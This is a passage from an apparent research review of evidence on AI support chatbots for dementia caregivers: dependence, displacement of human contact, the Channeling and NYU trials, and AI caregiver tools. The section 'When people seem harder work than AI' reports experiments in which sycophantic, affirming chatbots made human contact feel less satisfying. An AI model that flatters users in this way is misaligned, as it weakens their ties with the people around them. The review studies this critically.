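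The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people more dependent or less lonely. Fortune (2026) reported on a 28-day experiment in which half of 12,365 French adults had personal conversations with chatbots and the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot group reported a rise in loneliness. This is better evidence that chatbots can affect loneliness, but people can become lonelier without becoming dependent.

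People who cite the OpenAI and MIT trial often rely on its first version, from March 2025, which emphasised the differences between conditions more than the revision does. It reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, that this advantage shrank with heavy use, and that personal topics slightly increased loneliness. The claim about heavy use compares people by how much they chose to use the chatbot after randomisation, so it has the same weakness as the overall link between use and poor outcomes. The revision no longer presents the effects of voice and topic on loneliness as findings, and its main result is the link between chosen use and poor outcomes.

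### An AI companion against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University randomly assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games, which people might also find hard to put down. Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked whether participants were still chatting or playing.

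The word-game group matters because people may keep using something only because it is fun or easy to fit into their day. People still chatting with Replika might look addicted, but few would say that of people still playing word games.

The trial is less informative about people who seek out a companion or run into serious trouble with one. The researchers paid participants to do a fixed daily task, and most had not been looking for a companion. The chatbot group had about 90 people, so a serious problem that affected one user in 50 would have affected about two of them, too few to change the group's average much.

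Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Within the chatbot group, people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those people reported a greater impact on their relationships. The measure ignored direction, so someone who thought Replika had greatly helped her family life scored the same as someone who thought it had greatly harmed it. The researchers also didn't randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so someone who expects a lot from a companion might both see a mind in it and report large effects.

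### Who develops problematic use over a year

Suh and colleagues followed people for much longer, using participants from a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024. In that experiment, 60 people used AI as they normally would, and 89 talked to an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day about things such as stress and personal struggles. Those 89 became more attached to the AI and found it more empathetic, but neither group reported becoming more dependent over the five weeks.

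A year later, 114 of the 149 answered another survey. Of nine characteristics, including loneliness, impulsivity, mental health and earlier AI use, only age was reliably linked to problematic use. People's earlier reasons for using AI were more informative, as those more strongly motivated by escape, company, entertainment or practical help all scored higher on problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings and work through difficulties accounted for much more of this link than how often people used it, even for people who had started with practical motives.

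Suh and colleagues suggest that a drift towards emotional use could be an early warning of problematic use. But the survey measured problematic use only at the end of the year, so some people may already have had the problem at the start. It also measured the purpose of use at the same time, so it can't show that the purpose changed first.

The measures also overlap. Someone who turns to AI when she feels anxious scores higher on both emotional purpose and the problematic use scale, because both cover that behaviour. An alert based on this finding would flag almost everyone who uses support AI as intended, including people it helps. Emotional use would be a useful warning only if it predicted something the questionnaire doesn't already cover, such as lost sleep or missed appointments.

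### Trusting advice too much

People can also rely on an AI's judgement when they shouldn't. Someone can accept bad advice once a month and feel no urge to talk to the chatbot in between, while another person can ignore all its advice but be unable to close the app. Suh and colleagues therefore distinguish reliance on an AI's answers from difficulty controlling its use. Each problem may worsen the other in someone who hands over more and more decisions.

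Akbulut and colleagues measured both closeness and trust in a five-day study of relationship advice. One group used a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier conversations, another used one that had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third used one that had no information about them. Personalisation affected how much people disclosed and how open they were to advice, but repeated conversations had more effect on closeness and on how competent and useful the AI seemed. If feeling known made people dependent, the personalised chatbots should have stood out more.

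So switching off a chatbot's memory may do little to prevent attachment. Memory also made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial. However, everyone in the five-day study talked to an AI, so growing used to the daily surveys could explain some of the change over time. The researchers also planned the study to detect differences of 0.30 SD between versions, so it could have missed smaller ones that build up over months.

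The study included a behavioral measure of reliance. Participants proposed unusual uses for a household object with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were impossible. Accepting an impossible suggestion shows misplaced trust more directly than agreeing with a statement about trust. Researchers could test caregivers similarly by describing a difficult evening and asking them to plan what they would do without the chatbot.

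### A test of dependence

A sounder test combines evidence of how well someone functions while using the tool, how distressed they are when they lose access to it, and which skills they keep. Functioning includes sleep, work, caregiving, and contact with other people. For our caregiver, the relevant skills are calming herself after a quarrel, judging when her husband needs a doctor, and asking for help.

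Distress after losing access to a support AI is evidence of dependence when it lasts and when the person also functions worse, or can do less for herself, than if she had never had the tool. Distress alone is not enough, since people miss things that helped them. Dependence can also show while she still has the tool, if using it is harming her life and she has tried to cut down and can't.

Taking the tool away shows dependence only if researchers also know how people fare who never had it. Suppose they randomly divide caregivers into three groups. One never gets a chatbot, one gets it and keeps it, and one gets it for six months and then loses it. These are invented average PHQ-9 depression scores two months after the removal, where lower is better:

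| What the chatbot does | Never had it | Kept it | Lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only during use | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Teaches lasting skills | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Helps, but weakens people's own coping | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Has no effect on mood | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Caregivers who lose a chatbot that helps only during use end up 2 points worse off than those who keep it, but no worse off than those who never had one. They have lost a benefit, as someone does when their counsellor retires, though the drop can look like a withdrawal symptom. If the chatbot has weakened caregivers' own coping, those who lose it end up worse off than those who never had it. A trial that compares only caregivers who kept the chatbot with those who lost it would show harm from removal in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish dependence from the loss of a benefit.

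Depression scores would also miss people who badly want a chatbot that doesn't help them. In the last row, all three groups have the same score, but some of those who lost the chatbot might still think about it every evening. Researchers would have to ask about this desire separately.

A single person has no control group, so a clinician can only compare how she manages now with how she managed before, allowing for how much harder her situation has become. Suppose Ruth's phone line closes after she has relied on her counsellor for six years. If she cries and sleeps badly for a week, but then rings her brother and arranges another day at the day centre, she was not dependent on the counsellor.

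Suppose our caregiver's app shuts down. If she is irritable for two evenings, then goes to bed at eleven and starts ringing her sister again, the chatbot had been keeping her up but she had kept her ability to cope. Suppose instead that two months later she still can't settle at night, asks nobody for help and puts off calling the doctor because she no longer trusts her own judgement. If she used to manage all of this when her husband was just as ill, she had become dependent. A satisfaction survey the week before the shutdown might have missed this, because she could have been one of the app's happiest users.

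## Does support AI displace support from other people?

Support AI displaces human support when it causes people to have less contact with others or get less help from them. Displacement is different from dependence, and either can happen without the other. Our caregiver might be able to give up her chatbot tomorrow but already talk to her sister less because of it. Or she might be unable to give it up but still see as many people as before.

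### Replacing people, adding to them or leading back to them

Support AI displaces support from other people if a caregiver talks through her evening with a chatbot instead of ringing her sister. It adds to that support if she tells the chatbot things she would otherwise have told nobody. It leads to more contact with other people if it helps her work out how to ask her sister to take over on Saturdays, or fills in the day-care forms so that she has time for lunch with a friend.

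These possibilities predict different changes in her contact with other people:

| What the AI does | When she gets it | When she loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces people | Contact falls | Contact recovers, if the people are still there |
| Adds to people | No change | No change |
| Leads back to people | Contact rises | Contact falls, unless the new habits last |

Support AI can replace some of a person's contact with others, give her support she didn't have before, and lead her to new contact, all at the same time. She might ring her sister less, confide something new in the chatbot and join a support group she found through it, while her total hours with people hardly change. If the calls to her sister usually ended in a quarrel, both women might be happier with fewer of them. Researchers therefore have to measure wellbeing as well as contact, and work out how much one affects the other.

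### When paid helpers came to the house

In the 1980s the US government faced a similar question about whether families and friends would stop helping with tasks like cooking and cleaning if it paid for that help. *Channeling Effects on Informal Care* (Christianson, 1986) reports the results of an experiment known as Channeling. At ten sites, researchers randomly assigned 6,340 frail people aged 65 or over either to the programme or to the services their community already offered. In the programme, a case manager assessed each person's needs and arranged help at home. At five sites the managers mostly coordinated existing services, and at the other five they could also pay for a wide range of services from a common fund.

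Where managers mostly coordinated help, families showed no sign of doing less. Where managers could pay for help, the share of people with paid help for meals and housework rose by 20 to 25 percentage points, while the share with unpaid help from family or friends for the same tasks fell by 3 to 6 points.

The people who withdrew were mainly friends and neighbours, while the main caregivers, mostly daughters and wives, did not cut back. After a year, 16.3% of those in the paid-services programme who lived at home had a friend or neighbour helping them, compared with 21.4% of the control group. The researchers found no fall in the total hours of unpaid care, so measuring only hours would not have revealed this loss.

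At the sites with a common fund, caregivers helped more often with eating, perhaps because someone else was doing the shopping. At six months, 27.6% of them found life "not very satisfying", compared with 35.6% of the control group, though the two groups reported about the same strain from caring.

Channeling makes wholesale displacement by a chatbot seem less likely, but the comparison is loose. A daughter has no reason to wash a floor that a paid cleaner has just washed, whereas a caregiver can tell the same story to a chatbot and to her sister. On the other hand, Channeling's case managers planned their services around what the family already did, and no one plans a chatbot's use that way. Friends and neighbours could also see that paid help had arrived, but a sister can't see the chatbot, so any change in her support would probably start with the caregiver no longer asking for it.

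### How mediation analysis works

Losing contact with people makes someone worse off only if the contact was doing her good. Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of a tool's effect on an outcome, such as depression, passes through a middle step, such as time with other people:

indirect effect = effect of the tool on the middle step × effect of the middle step on the outcome

Suppose that in a randomised trial, caregivers with a chatbot spend 2 hours a week less with other people than the control group, and score 0.4 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression scale. Suppose also that each weekly hour with other people lowers the score by 0.3 points. The lost contact raises their scores by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points. Since their scores are still 0.4 points lower overall, everything else the chatbot does must lower them by 1 point. The chatbot helps these caregivers, but it would help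 them more than twice as much if they spent as much time with other people as the control group does.

Random assignment makes the 2 hours and the 0.4 points trustworthy, but not the 0.3 points per hour, because nobody assigned the caregivers their hours with other people. People with more of the middle step, here time with others, may differ in other ways that affect the outcome (Sharples, Papachristofi and colleagues, 2020, *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions*). A caregiver whose husband has a good month will probably go out more and also feel less depressed. If an hour with people lowers the score by only 0.1 points, the harm from losing 2 hours is 0.2 points instead of 0.6.

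*Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* sets out four conditions for the calculation to be right. The first three are that no unmeasured factor affects both who gets the tool and the middle step, both who gets the tool and the outcome, or both the middle step and the outcome. Randomisation usually ensures the first two. The fourth is that the tool doesn't change something else that affects both the middle step and the outcome. A chatbot that keeps caregivers up at night would violate this condition, since tired people may see fewer friends and also become more depressed. The analysis would then wrongly attribute harm from lost sleep to reduced contact with friends.

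Researchers can't use their data to rule out a hidden factor, but they can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong one would have to be to overturn the result.

A treatment can also change the middle step a lot without that step explaining much of the treatment's effect. Sharples and colleagues analysed a trial of a treatment for irregular heartbeat. Surgeons had also removed a small sac from the heart in 55% of treated patients and 30% of the control group. The treatment raised the share of patients with a normal rhythm by 17 percentage points, but the extra removals accounted for only about 1 of those points.

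### Counsellors who brought the family in

The NYU Caregiver Intervention provides the best evidence that outside support can help people get more support from their families. *Changes in social support as mediators* (Roth, Mittelman and colleagues, 2005) analysed the 312 of its 406 participants who cared for their husband or wife at home for at least a year. The programme increased the number of people who supported these caregivers, their satisfaction with that support and the help they got with caring. Greater satisfaction accounted for a significant part of the programme's effect on depression, partly because more satisfied caregivers found their situation less stressful.

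*Predictors of improvement in social support* (Drentea, Clay and colleagues, 2006) followed 200 of the trial's caregivers and found that those in the programme were more satisfied with their support over the first five years. Caregivers who had more emotional support, more visits and more people they felt close to also became more satisfied.

The finding that the programme brought in more supporters is fairly secure, because caregivers were randomly assigned to it. It is slightly less secure than a full intention-to-treat result, because the programme delayed nursing home admission and so may have affected who was still caring at home after a year. The evidence that greater satisfaction reduced depression is weaker. Depressed people may judge their friends more harshly, so caregivers might have become more satisfied because they were less depressed.

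Mittelman told the Fisher Center for Alzheimer's Research Foundation (2006) that the programme's lasting effect on depression was "largely achieved through improving social support". That claim is stronger than the analysis supports, which attributed a significant part of the effect to satisfaction with support but could not rule out other explanations.

The NYU counsellors met the relatives and worked on family conflicts, while a chatbot usually gets only one person's account. *Lessons Learned From an Effectiveness Evaluation of Inlife* reports a randomised trial of an online tool meant to help dementia caregivers draw on the people around them. After 16 weeks, caregivers given the tool felt no better supported than those on a waiting list, and the most active users had gained no more than the least active. A chatbot that encourages caregivers to contact relatives may be no more effective.

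### Two weeks without AI

A withdrawal design, like the test of dependence described earlier, takes a tool away from randomly chosen users. This design suits AI because people who have never used AI are becoming hard to find. It also suits AI because displacement may take years to develop, longer than most trials last, but may already have happened in established users.

Companies sometimes change or remove a product without planning an experiment. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) examines whether such a change to Replika led users to mourn and harmed their mental health. But an update usually reaches everyone at once, so no random group keeps the old version for comparison. Users' anger at the company may also add to their distress.

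Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. The one-day ban gave the control group a similar task, which the researchers hoped would reduce dropout and participants' tendency to give the answers they thought were expected. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

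These are the differences between the groups over the two weeks, in SDs:

| Outcome | Two-week ban compared with one-day ban |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 lower |
| Social support | 0.10 higher |
| Frequency of contact in person | 0.18 higher |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 higher (not significant) |
| Time spent socialising each day | 0.13 higher (not significant) |
| Time spent working each day | No clear difference |
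| Mood and general wellbeing | No clear difference |

The gap in socialising time grew significantly over the two weeks, so people may have needed some days to change their habits. The effect on loneliness, 0.10 SD, is small. If scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale have an SD of 10 points, this is a one-point difference, equivalent to answering one question one step more favourably.

Two weeks after the ban ended, people from the 14-day group were 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. They said they were using AI less, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference between the groups. The benefit may have lasted because people had got back in touch with friends. The later figure comes from a smaller group and a different statistical model, so we can't conclude that the benefit grew after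 the ban.

Contact with other people rose when AI was taken away, which fits the prediction that AI had been replacing them. Some participants' accounts also support this. When the researchers asked people in the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% described an improvement and 42.3% little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Others said they had more free time or spent less time on their devices. For them, AI might have displaced people only by taking up their time, as television or any other pastime does.

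### What the ban can and can't show

Most of these people didn't use AI for support. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The result is therefore evidence about losing a general assistant. A caregiver who loses an AI she confides in every night might turn to her sister for comfort, which could make the effect on contact larger. Or she might have nobody to turn to and become lonelier.

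Participants also knew which group they were in, and those giving up AI for two weeks may have made a point of seeing more people. The researchers paid an $80 bonus to people who kept to the 14-day ban but only $5.71 to those who kept to the one-day ban, and the larger bonus could have helped pay for going out with friends. Because everyone had volunteered to give up AI for money, people who felt they couldn't do without it are probably missing from the sample.

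The control group had a higher dropout rate. At the end of the ban, 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group. Two weeks later, 442 of the 625 participants answered, 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the control group. If control participants with busy social lives were the most likely to drop out, the ban would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted statistically for missing answers, and a separate analysis that gave more weight to people like those who had dropped out produced similar results at the end of the ban. But neither method can correct for unmeasured differences between those who stayed and those who left.

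The study also tested whether more social contact explained the fall in loneliness. In separate mediation analyses, extra time socialising after one week accounted for a reduction of 0.025 SD (interval 0.001 to 0.057), and greater satisfaction with social contact for 0.054 SD (0.010 to 0.104). Measuring both before the final loneliness score was a strength. But the analyses were exploratory, and people who already felt less lonely after three days might have socialised more and enjoyed it more by the end of the week.

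People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the ban, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not. Displacement may build up slowly as AI becomes part of someone's routine. But people chose when to open their accounts, so early adopters may differ from other people in ways that could also explain the result.

The experiment had no group that had never used AI, so it can't show whether users had less contact with other people than they would have had without AI. Some may have seen more people than usual during the ban just to make up for not using AI. OpenAI funded the payments to participants but, according to Zhao and colleagues, had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

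### When people seem harder work than AI

Support AI might make time with friends less enjoyable even if people see them as often as before. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 592 people to describe a personal problem and name someone they would normally discuss it with. Participants then discussed the problem with a chatbot that either affirmed their views or stayed neutral. Compared with the neutral group, those with the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). Such effects might end the caregiver's Sunday calls, but the experiment measured only expectations, not whether people contacted their confidant.

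In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. People with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so measuring only hours of contact would have missed this difference.

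They also came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap averaged 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 with the neutral chatbot. A mediation analysis linked this narrower gap to lower satisfaction. But someone disappointed with her friends will probably say both that they don't understand her and that she enjoys their company less, so the two answers may partly measure the same thing.

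Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the trial is good evidence that an affirming style lowers satisfaction at least slightly for three weeks compared with a neutral one. It is not evidence that talking to AI lowers satisfaction compared with not talking to it, because the researchers measured satisfaction every week but the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The researchers also chose topics where a user's plans might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, so the two styles may differ less in everyday conversation.

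Letting users choose the style may not solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to keep using the affirming one.

### Studies of people who choose to use AI for company

The experiments lasted two or three weeks. Longer studies have followed people who chose whether to use AI for company, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect.

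*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports the 12-month study of chatbot use and loneliness mentioned earlier. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people answered at least one of its four surveys and 979 answered all four. At any given time, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months.

The results depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the possible harm from chatbots the more surprising finding, but it is also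 the less secure one because it appeared only on the single question.

Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys can show which change came first, but they can't rule out confounding by events such as a husband's decline. Folk and Dunn asked about several major events, including breakups and moves, and found that they didn't predict more chatbot use. They urge caution because these analyses were exploratory.

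*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't show that anyone's contact had fallen. People who already see few friends may have more time for chatbots.

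The link through contact was also tiny. Someone whose use was 1 SD more intense would have wellbeing about 0.02 SD lower by this route. Zhang and colleagues' estimates don't support their conclusion that lower contact mainly explained the link between chatbot use and wellbeing. The association that didn't pass through contact was 0.05 to 0.06 SD, which wasn't statistically significant but was more than twice as large as the one that did.

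Heavy users and people who began with higher wellbeing were less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but 63% of the sample did not return, so the result depends heavily on whether the adjustment was right.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that an earlier study from the same laboratory found lower wellbeing among users who had small social networks and sought emotional support from AI companions. This might mean that isolated people are more easily harmed, or that those in distress are the most likely to seek support from AI companions. In the randomised trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, an affirming chatbot had no clearly greater effect on people with weaker social ties.

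*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts instead of surveys. The study compared the posts of 1,984 Replika users in the year before and the year after each first posted in a Replika forum. It matched these users with people whose earlier posts were similar but who used forums about ChatGPT-like chatbots, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither. It then subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes stable differences between the groups, such as Replika users having always been lonelier.

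The share of posts with signs of loneliness rose by about half a percentage point more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, and signs of suicidal thoughts also rose more. However, the method can't remove the effect of something else that happens just as people join. Interviewees often said they had turned to AI companions during loneliness, grief or a breakup, any of which could also make their posts sadder over the following year. The dates are also a problem, because a first post in a Replika forum may come months after someone starts using the app. By definition, users had no posts in those forums before that date, so if the later posts include ones from the forums, where people often discuss loneliness, the change in topic could account for some of the rise.

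Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that support from AI makes human relationships seem more demanding, until "people stop reaching out". The Reddit data can't confirm this because they don't include calls or visits. The closest measure, how much companion users replied to others on Reddit, fell relative to users of other chatbots and voice assistants, but not relative to people who posted about neither. Some interviewees had practised difficult conversations with their companion before having them with a real person, and in those cases AI led people back towards human contact.

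### What to measure

Researchers can ask each caregiver to name the people she would tell about a bad night and the people who would sit with her husband for an afternoon, then ask about the same people every few months. The names would show if she had lost a neighbour and gained a friend from a support group, while a count of supporters would stay the same. Some questionnaires also combine different kinds of supporter. *Caring for Dementia Caregivers* describes one with separate questions about family, friends and neighbours, in which the answers are averaged. The losses in Channeling were mostly among friends and neighbours, so researchers should report each answer separately.

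Hours of contact are easier to record in a short diary on randomly chosen days than to remember at the end of a month. The diary can separate visits, calls and messages, and leave out time spent caring for her husband. It also needs a question about how satisfying the contact was, because an affirming chatbot lowered satisfaction with that contact without changing the hours.

Researchers can ask a caregiver whom she turned to the last time she was upset or needed advice, with AI among the possible answers. They should also ask about the help she gives, because a trial that measures only the support she receives would miss support that other people lose. For example, if she used to listen to her sister's worries on Sundays and now talks to a chatbot instead, her sister has lost support too.

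The caregiver's sister can provide a second account of how often the two speak, whether she has offered to help lately and whether she knows what medication the caregiver's husband takes. Researchers would need the caregiver's permission to contact the sister. Relatives who agree to take part are probably closer to the caregiver than those who refuse, so their reports can supplement the caregiver's account but not replace it.

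Researchers need to know whether people act on a chatbot's referrals. A chatbot can suggest a day centre every night to a woman caring for her husband, and she may never ring one. With her permission, researchers can ask the centre whether her husband came and whether he was still coming three months later. They need to check the control group in the same way, because some caregivers would have found a day centre without the chatbot.

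## What has been shown for AI tools made for caregivers?

Most of the AI trials described so far enrolled students, new mothers or adults in general. Several teams have built AI tools for people like our caregiver, but few have measured burden or depression in enough people to tell whether the tools help. Researchers have run many more trials of older online programmes, and these trials give a better idea of how much benefit to expect.

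### Online programmes for dementia caregivers

*Effectiveness of eHealth Interventions in Alleviating Burden on Informal Caregivers* (Liang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) pooled 35 randomised trials with 3,388 caregivers of people with dementia. The programmes ran for 2 to 26 weeks on websites, phone apps or video calls, and the paper lists AI support for only one of them. This table shows the average benefit over the control groups in standard deviations (SDs), with confidence intervals. Negative values mean that caregivers in the programmes did worse than those in the control groups.

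| Programmes | Burden | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.42) | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.53) |
| With human support | 0.35 (0.11 to 0.60) | 0.42 (−0.01 to 0.86) |
| Self-guided | 0.14 (−0.06 to 0.35) | 0.06 (−0.19 to 0.32) |
| Up to 8 weeks | 0.46 (0.13 to 0.78) | 0.50 (−0.03 to 1.03) |
| Longer than 8 weeks | 0.13 (0.01 to 0.25) | 0.05 (−0.13 to 0.23) |
| App or messaging | 0.51 (0.10 to 0.91) | 0.61 (−0.24 to 1.46) |
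| Website | 0.18 (−0.04 to 0.41) | 0.15 (−0.05 to 0.35) |
| Video or phone call | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.24) | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) |

If Zarit scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 15, the average reduction in burden is about 4 points on the 88-point scale. Results varied so much that the likely effect in a new trial ranged from 1.10 SD better to 0.58 SD worse.

Programmes with human support seem to have reduced burden more than self-guided ones, and apps more than video calls, but neither difference was statistically significant. Short programmes seem to have reduced burden more than long ones, with borderline significance (p = 0.05). It would be surprising if eight weeks of help really worked better than six months, and the trials differed in other ways. Of the 16 short trials listed, 13 had 60 participants or fewer, compared with 7 of the 19 longer ones. Small trials give more erratic results,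 and those with disappointing results may be less likely to be published, though statistical tests found no sign of this.

There are other reasons to be cautious about these comparisons. The average benefit was larger against "enhanced" control groups (0.32 SD) than against "inert" ones (0.18 SD), the reverse of what one would expect. The list also describes one of the "self-guided" programmes as nurse-led.

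The most relevant figure for our 70-year-old caregiver may be the average benefit for burden in the ten trials mainly of husbands and wives, which was 0.18 SD, or less than 3 Zarit points. Across all the trials, the benefit was about 0.2 SD smaller for every ten-year increase in the caregivers' average age, though this trend was only just significant.

Another meta-analysis, *Online interventions for dementia caregiver burden and self-efficacy*, pooled 13 trials and found almost no effect on burden. The average improvement was 0.06 SD, with an interval from 0.12 SD worse to 0.25 SD better. The two reviews don't necessarily conflict, because a true average benefit of 0.10 to 0.25 SD would fit both.

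It is unclear which of these programmes a generative chatbot most resembles, because it involves no person but can respond to what a caregiver writes about her own husband. A chatbot might provide much of the same benefit as human support if that support helps by answering her particular questions. It probably can't replace human support if the support helps because she doesn't want to let a real person down.

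### A website with a chatbot

PDC30 (Positive Dementia Caregiving in 30 Days) is a self-guided website with information about dementia, exercises in psychological skills and a generative AI chatbot for personal advice. *A Parallel-Group Randomised Waitlist-Controlled Trial* (Cheng, 2026) reports results for 274 caregivers from 43 countries, all with at least mild symptoms of depression. A computer randomly assigned them to use PDC30 immediately or after a month on a waiting list. According to Syfrah, a site that lists registered trials, the trial excluded people who had taken part in training or therapy for dementia caregivers in the past year.

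After a month, the PDC30 group scored 1.79 points lower than the waiting list on the PHQ-9 depression scale (interval 0.64 to 2.93) and 1.59 points lower on a short Zarit scale of caregiver burden (0.49 to 2.69). These benefits equal 0.37 and 0.34 SD. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. The difference in depression is just above 1.7 points, the improvement at which British patients studied by Kounali and colleagues became more likely to report feeling better.

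Once the people on the waiting list got access, they caught up with the first group, and both groups kept their improvements for the next two months. Cheng sees this as further support for the programme. The pattern is consistent with a real benefit, but people who have waited a month for a website may also feel more hopeful when it opens. Because everyone had access from the second month, there was no group without access to compare against, so the trial can't show whether the benefit lasted. In Cheng's earlier Hong Kong trial, which taught caregivers to find positive meaning in caring, a large early effect later shrank.

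The trial also can't show how much the chatbot contributed. Participants found it the most helpful part, but everyone who used PDC30 got the information and exercises too. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) cites the trial's result as evidence for conversational AI, even though the review was meant to exclude programmes in which the AI's effect couldn't be separated from that of other components.

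### Practising a difficult conversation

NegotiAge uses AI to help caregivers rehearse conflicts. They watch short videos about negotiation, then practise with an on-screen character, such as an older person who refuses help with the cleaning or a sister who disagrees about how much care is needed. The AI picks the character's replies from more than 1,000 pre-written lines, so, unlike a generative chatbot, it can't make up a reply. All the exercises together take 45 minutes.

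*NegotiAge* (Ramirez-Zohfeld, Murawski et al., 2026) reported that the average Zarit burden score of 125 caregivers fell from 37.8 to 34.6 a month after the training. But every participant received some training, so the fall may have had other causes.

The researchers did randomise how many exercises people got, from one to four. They report that burden fell 5.28 points more with two or more exercises than with one. The randomisation makes this better evidence than the overall fall. But only one of the eight groups had a single exercise, so the comparison relies on about 16 people who got one exercise, if the groups were of equal size. The researchers were still collecting three-month data when the results appeared in June 2026.

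### What caregivers want and fear

Two studies asked caregivers what they thought of a chatbot without testing whether it helped them. In one, *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design*, Shi, Yoo and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot called Carey on OpenAI's GPT-4o and interviewed 16 family caregivers who had used it in eight prepared scenarios, including disruptive behaviour, family tension and burnout. The caregivers wanted information at any hour, a safe place to confide, emotional support, help in a crisis, advice that fitted their situation, and privacy.

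Participants liked Carey's speed and non-judgemental tone. They questioned whether they could trust its information, how well it fitted their circumstances and how much initiative it took, and they worried about relying on it too much emotionally. The researchers recruited through online dementia communities, so caregivers who rarely go online may have other worries. The researchers suggest that caregivers may use tools like Carey briefly, late at night or between tasks, which would be very different from our caregiver's ninety minutes a night.

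*Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025) describes a chatbot that is closer to START's sessions. Twenty-eight caregivers tried four versions and rated each one's empathy and how well they felt they worked together with it. The best versions drew on examples chosen by clinicians and could look up relevant material. The researchers found it hard to balance asking careful questions about a problem with giving prompt advice. START's graduates could explore a problem over weeks, but a caregiver whose husband is trying to leave the house at midnight needs an answer straight away. These ratings are judgements of conversations, so they have the same limits as response-level tests.

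### CareHeroes and BOTANIC

CareHeroes was an app that caregivers at two American memory clinics could use for 12 months to record a relative's symptoms for the clinic, check their own mood and burden, and ask a chatbot questions. The chatbot matched each question to a stored one and replied with text from a psychiatrist's guide for dementia caregivers, rather than generating its own answers.

In *An Evidence-Based IT Program With Chatbot to Support Caregiving and Clinical Care*, Ruggiano, Brown and colleagues (2024) enrolled 21 caregivers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Only 13 completed the Zarit caregiver burden scale at three months, and their average score was the same as at the start (21.9). The article describes the 88-point version of the scale but classes two-thirds of the caregivers as highly burdened at the start, which makes sense only on a shorter version. Too few people completed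 the 12-month interviews for the researchers to analyse them.

Twelve caregivers answered two questions about depression, and their average score fell from 1.67 to 1.08 out of 6. The researchers call this significant (p = 0.03), but they used a one-sided test. A standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07. The study had no control group, so the fall would be weak evidence of a benefit at either p-value.

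The chatbot was the most popular feature, but caregivers opened it only 44 times in about 20 months, or roughly twice each. The pilot therefore provides very little evidence about the effects of regular use.

Researchers in Singapore designed the chatbot BOTANIC to detect caregiver burden from conversation. In their protocol, *Development and feasibility testing of an AI-powered chatbot for early detection*, Shankar, Bundele and colleagues (2025) plan to have 20 caregivers use it on the messaging app Telegram for 12 weeks. Software will score their messages for signs of burden, such as words about stress or tiredness. The researchers will compare that score with the Zarit scale and with depression and anxiety questionnaires at the start and end.

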